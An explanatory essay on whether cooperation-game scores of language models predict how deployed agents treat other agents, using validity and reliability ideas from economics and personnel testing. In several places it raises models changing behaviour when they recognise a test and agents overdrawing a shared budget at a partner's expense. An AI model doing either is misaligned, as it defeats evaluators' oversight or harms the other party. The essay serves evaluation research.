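# Testing whether cooperation games predict how deployed AI agents behave

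## What it means for a game score to predict an agent's conduct

A cooperation game, of which the Prisoner's Dilemma is the best known, is a simplified task with fixed payoffs in which players can gain at the group's expense or give up some of their own payoff to benefit the group. Experimental economists have published many studies of people playing these games. Researchers now have large language models play them too, and usually report the share of moves in which a model cooperated. Companies use the same models to build agents, which are software that reads messages, calls tools and spends money on somebody's behalf. Some of these agents deal with agents that other people run, and a model's cooperation rate seems like an obvious way to predict how it will treat them.

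Suppose a model cooperates in 80% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds. One firm uses it to build a purchasing agent that shares a budget with a supplier's agent, and another uses it to build a coding agent that edits a codebase alongside a stranger's agent. Neither firm should expect its agent to deal fairly 80% of the time. Editing a codebase, for example, has no rounds or fixed payoffs from which to calculate such a percentage. The score could still be useful in a weaker way, if agents built on high-scoring models tend to treat strangers better than agents built on low-scoring ones. Researchers can test whether this difference exists.

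### Two games and a percentage

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among models, used this Prisoner's Dilemma (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). But each player gets only 1 point if both defect, compared with 2 if both cooperate.

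Their public goods game has three players. The payoffs are the same as if each player had one unit and either kept it or contributed it to a pot, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. If *k* of the other two contribute, a player gets 1 + *k*/2 by keeping the unit and (*k* + 1)/2 by contributing it, so keeping always yields half a unit more. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5, compared with 1 if nobody does. If only one player keeps the unit, that player gets 2 and the other two get 1 each.

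A cooperation rate is the share of an agent's choices that are cooperative, so eight cooperative moves in a ten-round game give a rate of 0.8. Researchers then average over many games, which can hide differences in how agents play individual games. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had commercial models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 41.5% of moves and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in 43.5%. But Qwen3 either cooperated throughout or defected throughout in 60% of its games, compared with 9% for Claude Haiku.

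The average also doesn't show when an agent cooperates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) studied ten-round games whose length the players knew. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. A firm that shares a budget has good reason to care whether an agent stops cooperating in the final round.

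### Terms for judging a prediction

Psychologists who build tests have a settled vocabulary for this problem, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applied part of it to the evaluation of AI agents. Researchers intend a cooperation rate as a disposition measure, a score for what an agent tends to do. A capability score, by contrast, captures what a model can do on tests of knowledge, reasoning or instruction following. The other terms describe how a score relates to the world:

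- The *criterion* is the outcome outside the test that the score should predict, such as how far a purchasing agent overdraws a shared budget.
- *Predictive validity* is how well a score taken earlier forecasts a criterion observed later: game scores from January set against overdrafts from February to June.
- *Concurrent validity* is the same relation with score and criterion taken at about the same time: game scores from June set against overdrafts from June.
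- *Construct validity* is whether the score captures what its name promises. An agent that cooperates because it misread the payoff table has a high rate and no cooperative disposition.
- *Reliability* is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A model that scores 80% on Monday and 45% on Thursday, under identical conditions, has an unreliable score.
- *Incremental validity* is the improvement in prediction that a score adds to what is already known, here capability scores. If a model's place on a reasoning leaderboard already forecasts its agent's overdrafts, the game score has to forecast some of what is left over.

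A firm picks a model before the conduct happens, so it needs predictive validity, which means that game scores predict later conduct. Concurrent evidence, which compares scores with conduct already on record, is easier to collect but weaker, because the developer may have changed the model in response to that conduct. The score's reliability limits both kinds of validity. Personnel psychologists have formulas that correct for a noisy measure, but these can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

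There is weak evidence that a disposition measure might have incremental validity, meaning that it would add information that capability scores lack. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between capability and cooperation across eight models, on tasks where helpers gave up nothing by helping. With so few models, though, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the two could still be strongly correlated.

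The criterion, which is the outcome the score is meant to predict, should be checked as carefully as the score. It can miss part of what matters (*criterion deficiency*) or be affected by something irrelevant (*criterion contamination*). *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a game that shows both problems on a small scale. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining savings with probability *p*.

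If the outcome is whether a group reaches the target, groups of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of xAI's Grok 4.20 tie, because both reached it in every game. But the Grok players kept paying into a pool that was already full. Over the whole range of risks, they lost 80% of the payoff they could have had, while the Gemini players lost 21%. The outcome is deficient because it ignores this waste. It is also open to contamination, because other players affect it. When Qwen3-235B, which usually paid nothing in the last round, took one of the six seats, the Gemini groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Grading the five Gemini players on group success would penalise them for Qwen's conduct. Whether a project finished within budget has the same two faults as an outcome, since the other agent may have given up its share or prices may have fallen.

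Often someone must also judge whether an action was cooperative, and different judges need to agree. Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation, which he picked to cover known failures, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges.

### An agent is more than its model

A deployed agent is a model plus a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The agent follows the instructions of a person or firm, called its principal, and interacts with particular partners. A scaffold that stores records of past dealings, or holds large payments until a person approves them, can change the agent's conduct even when the model stays the same. In game studies, the bare model commonly gets a short prompt and plays with a copy of itself.

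The principal's words alone can move the score across most of its range. Han and colleagues gave each player one extra line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3-235B cooperated in 80% of moves under the selfish line and in 7% under the cooperative one. The 80% model from the opening example therefore exists, at least under this prompt. Han and colleagues suspect, but do not firmly claim, that the cause is the prompt's story about a criminal interrogation, in which a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the interrogator. A firm that wrote the cooperative line into its agent's instructions would probably not expect so little cooperation.

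An agent's opponents affect its score just as much. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated in the first round. After that, it cooperated 93% of the time when its opponent had just cooperated and 4.5% of the time when its opponent had just defected. At those rates, over ten rounds it would cooperate about 94% of the time against an opponent that always cooperates and about 14% of the time against one that always defects. Its published cooperation rate of 71.5% therefore depends partly on which opponents it played.

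A cooperation score from games with a fixed partner is a doubtful guide to how an agent will treat strangers. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation that models sustained through repeated play fell drastically when their co-players varied. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared smaller open models with people. The people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with shuffled ones, while most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when the partners changed. Whether a fixed-partner score overstates or understates cooperation with strangers therefore seems to depend on the model.

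### The same game in other units and other languages

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change how the options rank, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play exactly as before. Han and colleagues tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that stated its payoffs as penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10. They multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran every version in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The rates below are averages over the cooperative and selfish instructions.

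| Model | Lowest and highest rate across ten payoff scales | Lowest and highest rate across five languages, original payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%–45% | 26%–69% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (OpenAI) | 44%–68% | 47%–86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%–87% | 70%–83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40%–49% | 37%–45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%–91% | 54%–99% |

For prediction, the order of the models matters more than the width of the ranges. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest scale, where the prompt shows penalties such as 0.02 and 0.06, but the most cooperative at the original scale. A firm choosing a supplier by cooperation rate would therefore have ranked Grok last or first depending on which scale the experimenter used. People respond to stakes too, but Han and colleagues note that the effects in humans are usually modest and tend to run in one direction within a game.

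Claude Haiku, the model least affected by rescaling, varied a great deal with language. Part of this variation may come from flawed prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but ask the player to maximize a reward. Without those two languages, Claude Haiku still ranges from 26% in Vietnamese to 44% in English.

### When an even split looks like cooperation

The collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues raises a different doubt, about what the cooperative choice indicates. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone pays this share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep (1 − *p*) × 40 units, where *p* is the risk of losing everything when the group misses the target. These amounts are equal at *p* = ½, so a group maximizing expected payoff should pay nothing below that risk and 20 units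 each above it.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money protected nobody. In that case Claude Haiku paid 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen3 18.0 and Grok 37.4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

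The prompt's two hints at an equal split don't seem to explain the pattern, because when Huynh and colleagues deleted them, no model paid less and Qwen3 nearly doubled its contribution. A model can still work out the equal split, since 120 divided by six players and ten rounds is 2. Adding a sentence that only the player's own cash payoff mattered did change play at zero risk, where Claude Haiku then paid 0.3 units and Gemini 1.4. With the same sentence at 10% risk, both paid about 20 again.

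Huynh and colleagues call this a default, which describes the behavior but not any reasoning behind it. Risk aversion might explain flat payments at positive risk, but it cannot explain payments at zero risk. This kind of default might well carry over to a shared budget, where an even split is easy to compute. It gives much less guidance in a codebase, where there is no clear way to divide a refactoring in half.

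The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from a funder of research in this area, adds that the classic games are very simple and probably appear in training data, and that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. It also warns that apparent cooperation may reflect weak strategic ability. That concern applies less to the six recent models tested by Tewolde and colleagues, which all defected throughout in one-shot dilemmas, mostly citing self-interest. But if every model gets the same score, the score cannot predict differences in how they behave.

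### Why some transfer is still plausible

Models differ in how much they cooperate in games, partly according to who developed them. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models scored similarly on coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of that variation than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four larger models, from two successive releases, all had rates between 69% and 71.5%. If training affects cooperation across many games, it may also affect how models handle a shared budget.

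Even the data of Han and colleagues give this idea some support. The model's identity accounted for 45% of the variance in average cooperation rates, payoff scale by itself for 6% and language by itself for under 2%. Another 35% came from models responding differently to scale and language, and this is the part that changes how the models rank. Claude Haiku 4.5, the one model that both Affonso and Han's group tested, scored about 40% in each study despite different prompts and payoffs, though that may be luck. Predicting conduct from one game to another already looks harder. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in 75% of Prisoner's Dilemma moves, far more than Claude Haiku, but the two paid almost the same amount in the collective-risk game.

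The steadiness is also mostly limited to Anthropic's models. Among OpenAI's small models the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and in Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, so a firm that upgrades its agent's model cannot assume the old score still applies because the same company made the new one. Affonso ran the larger models only once per game and opponent. They faced fixed strategies, while the smaller models also played one another, so a comparison of the two groups cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the opponent. He also did not test whether the differences persist under real economic stakes. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) related the play of 41 models to how teams of agents performed on scientific work, which is at least an outcome outside the game.

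## Human cooperation games compared with behavior outside the laboratory

Economists have studied for about two decades whether people who cooperate in games also cooperate elsewhere, and they still disagree. Their conclusions depend largely on which outcome they chose, how often they observed it and how large a correlation they consider useful.

### Borrowers in Peru

In *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Karlan (2005) had 864 members of FINCA, a Peruvian microcredit program, play two games, then collected their loan records a year later. A test of predictive validity should measure the outcome after the game scores, as this study did. FINCA lends to groups of poor women who run small businesses. Each woman has her own loan but shares responsibility for the others' repayments.

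The first was a trust game. Two players got three coins each, worth roughly half a day's income. Player A could pass any number of coins to Player B, Karlan doubled whatever A passed, and B then chose how much to give back. Economists usually read A's transfer as a measure of trust and B's return as a measure of trustworthiness.

Among borrowers, returning 50% instead of 25% as Player B predicted a 7.4-percentage-point lower probability of default and a 6.1-point lower probability of dropping out of the program for default or discipline. About a quarter of members dropped out for one of those reasons. The relationship held after Karlan controlled for demographics, social ties and answers to three standard survey questions about trust, so the game added some predictive power beyond those measures.

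A lender who treated Player A's transfer as a measure of trust and chose borrowers by it would have picked worse customers. A borrower who passed all her coins was 14.5 percentage points more likely to drop out than one who passed none, and she also saved less. A trusting member should save more, because FINCA members' savings are at risk if others in the group default. Karlan suspects that the transfer measured a taste for gambling. Passing coins lost money on average, members who borrowed more than they saved passed more, and players often handed over their coins with the words "Voy a jugar" ("I am going to play").

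In the second game, a public goods game, each member got one coin and privately chose whether to keep it or hand it back. If at least 80% of the group handed theirs back, everyone received two coins. This choice did not predict loan or savings outcomes. Contributors were an estimated 2 percentage points less likely to drop out, with a 95% interval from about 10 points less likely to 5 points more likely. The rules may partly explain this result. Contribution rates averaged 81%, close to the threshold, so even a selfish member had good reason to hand back her coin if she thought it would decide the result.

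Karlan also tested whether B returned money because of her own character or because she feared meeting her partner again. He compared partners from the same lending group with partners from different groups and found no difference. In that analysis, the estimate for dropping out stayed the same size but its standard error doubled, so the check is weak. Players who lived farther from the rest of their group returned less, which does look like fear of reprisal.

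### Forests, fishing grounds and donations

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a forest. It used an experiment to identify each group's conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. These members spent their own time monitoring the forest, which was one of the main ways they got others to cooperate.

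The evidence here is concurrent, since the trees had been growing for years before anyone played a game. A well-run forest might make its users more cooperative, or good rainfall might improve both the forest and cooperation. Rustagi's later paper, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, gives evidence against the rainfall explanation. He found effects on young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but none on conifers, which cattle avoid. Better rainfall should have helped both. He also concluded that a group needs both formal rules and civic-minded members who enforce them, so a count of cooperators alone would not have been enough to forecast the state of a forest.

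Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, found a similar result for individuals instead of groups. They studied Brazilian fishers who made their living mainly from fishing grounds open to everyone. They judged how hard each fisher exploited the grounds by the size of the openings in the fisher's nets and traps, since smaller openings take more of the young stock. Fishers who were more cooperative in the laboratory exploited the grounds less, and so did those who were more patient.

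Fehr and Leibbrandt treat cooperativeness and impatience as distinct traits. Both matter because overfishing reduces the neighbors' catch and also the fisher's own catch next year. An impatient fisher may therefore overfish without being especially selfish, and a cooperation game alone would not detect this.

*Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?* (Benz and Meier, 2008) compared giving in donation experiments with the same people's giving in a very similar situation outside the laboratory, an ordinary charitable decision at the University of Zurich. People gave more generously in the experiments, but those who gave more in one setting also tended to give more in the other. The experiments therefore predicted poorly how much people would give, but were better at predicting who would give more.

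### An average correlation of 0.14

A study that tested many games and outcomes together found weaker links than these. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same participants play a variety of games, observed several of their social behaviors in the field and asked about their past behavior. The games explained neither their field behavior nor their reported past behavior well. In their review of earlier tests, only 39.7% of the reported correlations between game and field behavior were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14.

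Suppose someone has to pick the more cooperative of two people and chooses the one with the higher game score. At a correlation of 0.14, and with roughly normal distributions, that choice is right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Karlan's successful result is about the same size. A rough conversion of his published estimates gives a correlation of about 0.16 between what Player B returned and whether she avoided being dropped from the program, and about 0.02 for contributing to the public good. His numbers are therefore closer to Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. A correlation of 0.16 might be profitable for a lender with thousands of customers, but it would be of little help to a firm choosing between two agents.

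The average also includes outcomes that researchers had not agreed in advance each game should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out that researchers can explain away a missing correlation by saying the game was never meant to predict that behavior, and justify a correlation they do find with an analogy made up afterwards. This encourages selective reporting, so even 0.14 could be too high. For example, after the public goods game failed to predict repayment, Karlan suggested that it might better predict contributions to schools, wells or clinics. He may be right, but his study did not test that prediction.

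Navarro-Martinez and Pirla collected the settings that economists expect these games to describe, so that researchers could commit to settings in advance. They reviewed 52 papers from leading journals, excluding any with field data, and 34 named a setting. Two of the eight trust-game papers and none of the nine public goods papers mentioned finance, insurance or investment. Three of the public goods papers mentioned group and team dynamics. These counts are very small, but they fit the result from Peru, where the trust game predicted loan repayment and the public goods game didn't. A survey of experimental economists produced a broadly similar list of settings.

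### Levitt and List against Camerer

The dispute over whether any such transfer should be expected began in earnest with Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*. They modeled a person who chooses an action *a* to maximize

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

*W* is the value of the money gained, *M* is the moral gain or loss from the action, *v* is the stakes, *n* is the social norms that apply, and *s* is the scrutiny by others. A laboratory can differ from ordinary life in each of these. Participants know that a researcher is watching, which gives *M* more weight, and they usually play for small sums, which gives *W* less. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, an account of this work, concludes that laboratory results may overstate how altruistic people are when more money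 is at stake.

Levitt and List add that people bring their own experiences and norms into a game, and that the people who volunteer for an experiment may differ from those who take part in a particular market. If the laboratory and the field differ in any of these ways, people may behave differently in them.

Colin Camerer wrote the best-known reply, which *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) summarizes and criticizes. Camerer argued that most experiments test general theories of how behavior responds to incentives, rules and information, so they need not reproduce any particular outside setting. He also argued that experimenters can change the features Levitt and List object to, for example by raising the stakes, making decisions anonymous or recruiting fishers instead of students. He found that laboratory and field results mostly agreed where researchers had matched the laboratory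 closely to the field.

Camerer's first argument doesn't help much with forecasting conduct. A lender needs a game score to predict loan repayment, whether or not the experiment advanced economic theory. His claim about close matching is more useful, and Benz and Meier's donation data support it. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) replied in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions required more field experiments that bridge the laboratory and the field. The later review's average correlation of 0.14 suggests that their caution was reasonable.

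Some of Levitt and List's objections matter less for prediction than they seem to. If being watched makes everybody 20 points more generous, the experiment overstates generosity but still ranks people correctly. The ranking changes only if scrutiny affects some people more than others. Similarly, when AI models recognize a test and change their behavior, their scores can still rank them correctly if all the models shift by the same amount, but not if only a few shift.

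### One decision is a noisy measure

A low correlation can also come from poor measurement. Whether somebody helps a stranger on a given day depends on their mood, how rushed they are and whether a stranger needs help. One round of a game is also a noisy measure. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had the same people play three games on seven occasions and recorded their daily prosocial behavior, meaning acts that benefit others, for 14 days. The games correlated weakly with any single act. Adding up more acts and more game rounds made the games much better predictors.

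Participants reported their own acts by going back over each day, so people who like to think of themselves as generous may have exaggerated and raised the correlation. Collecting more days of reports would not fix this.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain that averaging should bring. If one measurement has reliability *ρ*, the average of *k* comparable measurements has reliability

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

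The observed correlation between a game and behavior outside it equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if the true correlation were 0.70, and the reliabilities were 0.4 for one game session and 0.1 for one day of behavior outside the game, the observed correlation would be 0.70 × √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.14.

Averaging seven sessions raises the reliability of the game score to 2.8/3.4, or 0.82. Averaging 14 days raises the reliability of the outcome to 1.4/2.3, or 0.61. The observed correlation becomes 0.70 × √(0.82 × 0.61) = 0.50. The same calculation gives the other combinations:

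| | One day of acts | Fourteen days of acts |
|---|---|---|
| One game session | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Seven game sessions | 0.20 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.50, if two people are compared, the one who scores higher in the game is also more cooperative outside it about two times in three. Most of the gain in this example comes from observing more days, because the single day was a noisier measure than the game. A researcher who only added game sessions would raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.20 and might wrongly conclude that the game was a poor predictor.

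But the same 0.14 could arise in a less hopeful way. If one session had a reliability of 0.8 and one day of acts 0.5, the true correlation would be only 0.22, and seven sessions and 14 days would raise the observed figure to just 0.21. A low correlation between one game and one act is compatible with both stories. Researchers can tell them apart only by measuring the same people repeatedly, as Wang and Navarro-Martinez did. (Personnel psychologists often correct for an unreliable criterion by formula instead.)

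### From people to AI agents

Karlan's two games suggest choosing a test whose incentives resemble those of the job. A supplier's agent that takes payment first and delivers later is like Player B, who holds somebody else's money and decides how much to return. Agents that draw on a shared budget are closer to the fishers, because each withdrawal an agent makes leaves less for the others and for itself later. An ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has neither feature. Researchers should say which outcome they expect a game to predict before looking at any outcomes.

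Aggregating many measurements should also help with agents, and it is easier to do than with people. A firm can run a model through hundreds of games and judge its conduct over hundreds of dealings instead of a single event such as an overdraft. However, the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that errors in separate measurements are independent. A thousand runs of one prompt share any bias that prompt introduces, so their average can be very consistent but still misleading.

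Han and colleagues attributed 45% of the variance to the model itself and 35% to models responding differently to scale and language. If those shares are accurate, a score from a prompt with one combination of scale and language has a reliability of about 0.56 (45/80) for ranking models. Averaging over prompts with ten randomly chosen combinations would raise the reliability to about 0.93, by the Spearman-Brown formula. These estimates are shaky because they rest on only five models, and they cover only one game.

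Two advantages of the human studies are harder to reproduce with AI agents. Karlan checked whether the same women who returned coins in the game later repaid their loans, whereas a firm deploys a tested model with a new scaffold and new instructions. Karlan could also score 307 people as Player B, enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.16 from zero. Researchers have at most a few dozen models to compare, many of them closely related, and running one model ten thousand times makes its score more precise without adding to that number.

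## Hiring tests checked against job performance

Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose and manage staff, have the longest record of checking test scores against what people later do. Their main difficulty is that employers see job performance only for the people they hire. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to account for the applicants who were not hired, and a firm that wants to predict how AI agents will behave will have to make some of the same choices.

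### Testing applicants or testing staff

In a predictive design, an employer tests all applicants, hires without using the scores, and measures the new employees' performance months or years later. In a concurrent design, it tests current staff, whose performance it can rate straight away. Most of the evidence comes from concurrent studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, report that 98% of the studies in a review of work samples (tests in which people do a piece of the job) were concurrent, as were 78% of those in a European review of cognitive tests.

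A concurrent study misses people who did the job badly and left. Those who stayed have learned from the work, which may have raised their scores, and they may put less effort into the test than applicants who need a job. A predictive study avoids these problems, but it takes longer, and few employers want to ignore scores they have paid for when hiring. If they hire by the scores, they never find out how the low scorers would have done. Some of the people they hire will also leave before anyone measures their performance.

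A firm that runs a predictive study of AI agents would likewise have to choose its models without using their game scores. A concurrent study would miss any agent the firm had already withdrawn for overdrawing a shared budget, and new instructions or stored memories may have changed the agents still in use.

Testing models has two advantages over testing job applicants. If a developer keeps the exact version available, researchers can test the same model months after a firm deployed it, though they should still choose the game before they see how the model behaved in deployment. A firm can also give every candidate model a share of the same work, whereas an employer with one vacancy can't hire every applicant.

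### Two corrections with worked numbers

Suppose a test correlates 0.25 with supervisors' ratings of the people an employer hired. Psychologists often correct this figure twice to estimate how well the test would predict actual performance among all applicants.

Reviewers first allow for noise in the ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25/√0.60 = 0.32. Reviewers don't correct for noise in the test, because the employer has to choose people by the noisy score. They have assumed rating reliabilities of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.80, which would raise 0.25 to 0.35, 0.32 and 0.28 respectively.

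The other correction is for range restriction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores differ little, while everything else that affects their work varies as much as before. The test then correlates less with performance among employees than it would among applicants. Let *r* be the correlation among employees, and let *U* be the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. Thorndike's Case II formula gives the correlation among applicants as

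*Ur* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²)

With *r* = 0.25 and *U* = 1.5, this is 0.375/√1.078 = 0.36. Applying both corrections, reliability first, turns 0.25 into 0.46.

The formula is right if the employer selected people by the test score itself and if the relation between score and performance is the same for low scorers as for high scorers. An employer that never hired low scorers can't check the second condition.

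### How 0.51 became 0.31

The best-known figure in the field is a correlation of 0.51 between job performance and general mental ability, the broad ability to reason and learn that cognitive tests measure. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reported it in a summary of 85 years of research on 19 selection procedures. The figure came from Hunter's earlier analysis of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service gave to workers and jobseekers. The average observed correlation for jobs of medium complexity was 0.28. Correcting for ratings with a reliability of 0.60 raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction with *U* = 1.5 raised it to 0.51.

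Hunter had no scores for the applicants to each job, so he used the spread of scores among employees pooled from all the jobs. Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that this made *U* far too large. The employers in these studies had chosen their staff without seeing the GATB scores, and choosing by another method narrows the spread of those scores only to the extent that it picks the same people the GATB would.

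The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around 0.5. At that level, hiring the top 30% of applicants by one method reduces the spread of scores on the other by only 10%, so *U* is about 1.1. A *U* of 1.5 would require a method that correlated 0.8 with the GATB and employers who hired about one applicant in twenty. A later set of 264 GATB studies had a *U* of 1.06. Sackett and colleagues acknowledged that they had used the flawed correction methods themselves and taught them to their students.

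They removed the range correction, included jobs of every complexity and added a European and a British review, which gave an estimate of 0.31. The average observed correlations in the studies they combined were between 0.21 and 0.29, close to Hunter's 0.28. Hunter's own estimate without the range correction was 0.36, so most of the fall from 0.51 came from removing that correction. A study of AI agents should report the observed correlation first and then each correction separately, so that readers can undo any correction they don't accept.

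### What the critics replied

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. Other critics add that when employers hire on a combination of tests, that combination may have a correlation much higher than 0.5 with the test under study. They also point out that not knowing the spread of applicants' scores is no reason to assume that it equaled the spread of employees' scores.

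Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defended Hunter's use of the whole workforce as the applicant pool, because employment offices used the GATB to refer unemployed people to many kinds of jobs. This is a fair defense of 0.51 for that purpose, and Cucina and Hayes accept that validity may be lower when a single employer selects among its own applicants. They also cite an older review in which average validity was 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent studies. They take this as a sign that range restriction is similar in both designs, but it could be similar because it is small in both.

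Their better argument is about the measure of job performance, supervisors' ratings, which depend partly on office relationships and on how much of the work a supervisor sees. In data that Hunter had collected separately from the GATB studies, mental ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks, corrected only for unreliability. Switching from ratings to hands-on tests changed the estimate more than Hunter's disputed range correction did.

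Cucina and Hayes report an objection by Sackett and colleagues that hands-on tests measure people's best work, not their usual work. Cucina and Hayes doubt this because people who know a test is only for research may not try their hardest. An agent's best performance may be the right thing for a capability score to predict, but a cooperation score should predict what the agent usually does. A staged exercise in which an agent shares a budget with a researcher's agent would be precise and easy to repeat, but it could give a misleading result if the agent recognized it as a test.

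The usual rating, the principal's satisfaction, is even less suitable for measuring cooperation. A firm may give its purchasing agent top marks because the agent took more than its share of a joint budget. Researchers who relied on that rating could then conclude that cooperative models make bad agents, so they need to record how the other side fared.

### Released models as a restricted range

Developers test models before release and hold some back, so released models probably vary less in behavior than all trained models do. A correlation measured only among released models may therefore understate how well a game score would predict behavior across all trained models.

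The size of the correction depends on how developers choose which models to release. Suppose the correlation among released models is 0.25. If developers had released the half of their models with the highest cooperation scores, *U* would be 1.67 and the corrected correlation 0.40. If they had instead released the half with the highest scores on a safety test, and those scores correlated 0.5 with the cooperation scores, *U* would be 1.09 and the corrected correlation 0.27. The second case looks more realistic, since developers do not generally choose which models to release by how they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers who assumed the first case would repeat the mistake that Sackett and colleagues found in Hunter's analysis.

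Whether to correct the correlation depends on who will use the score. A developer deciding which model to release chooses from the wider range, so it needs the corrected correlation. It could estimate *U* directly by running the games on the models it held back. A firm buying a model can choose only among released ones, so it needs the correlation among those. It might still need a correction if the agents in the study covered only part of the market, for example because most firms had picked models from two developers.

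### What a validity study has to contain

Two American documents set out what counts as adequate evidence for a hiring test. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, describe how employers can justify a test that screens out people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a higher rate than another. The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) come from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), and the American Psychological Association has adopted them as an official statement. The requirements in both documents carry over fairly well to choosing between AI models.

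The Guidelines say that a validity study should be based on a review of the job, normally a job analysis, which sets out the work people do and which parts matter most. For an agent, the review would cover which other agents it deals with, whether it meets them again, what it could take from them and who would notice if it did. "Purchasing agent" is too broad a description, because one such agent may pay on delivery while another holds a supplier's deposit for a month.

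Some evidence suggests that tying a test to the job improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues estimate that general conscientiousness questionnaires correlate 0.19 with job performance, while versions that ask about behavior at work correlate 0.25. For extraversion, the correlations are 0.10 and 0.21. This fits the lesson from Karlan's study of borrowers that a game should resemble the job.

The criterion also needs justification. Under the Guidelines, it should represent important work behavior or outcomes. An employer may use a few simple measures, such as error rates or absence, without a full job analysis if it can show that they matter. Overdrafts on a shared budget might qualify. SIOP also asks that a criterion be relevant, reliable and free of contamination. Researchers can check the reliability of an agent's record by comparing its conduct in odd-numbered and even-numbered weeks,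 which is better than assuming the reliability of 0.60 from studies of supervisors.

An employer must also judge whether it has enough people for a meaningful study. The Guidelines let employers pool jobs that involve substantially the same major work behaviors. Firms could pool data on their AI purchasing agents in the same way, but if ten firms used the same model, the pooled data would still be evidence about only one model.

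Cross-validation means checking a prediction on cases not used to build it. The Guidelines recommend either cross-validation or a large sample, because researchers who try many tests and report the best one will overstate its validity. Suppose they try 20 games on 25 models, and the games are unrelated to one another and to conduct. The best of the 20 will still show a correlation of about 0.38 on average, which is higher than the revised estimate for general mental ability. The same game's correlation on 25 new models would average zero.

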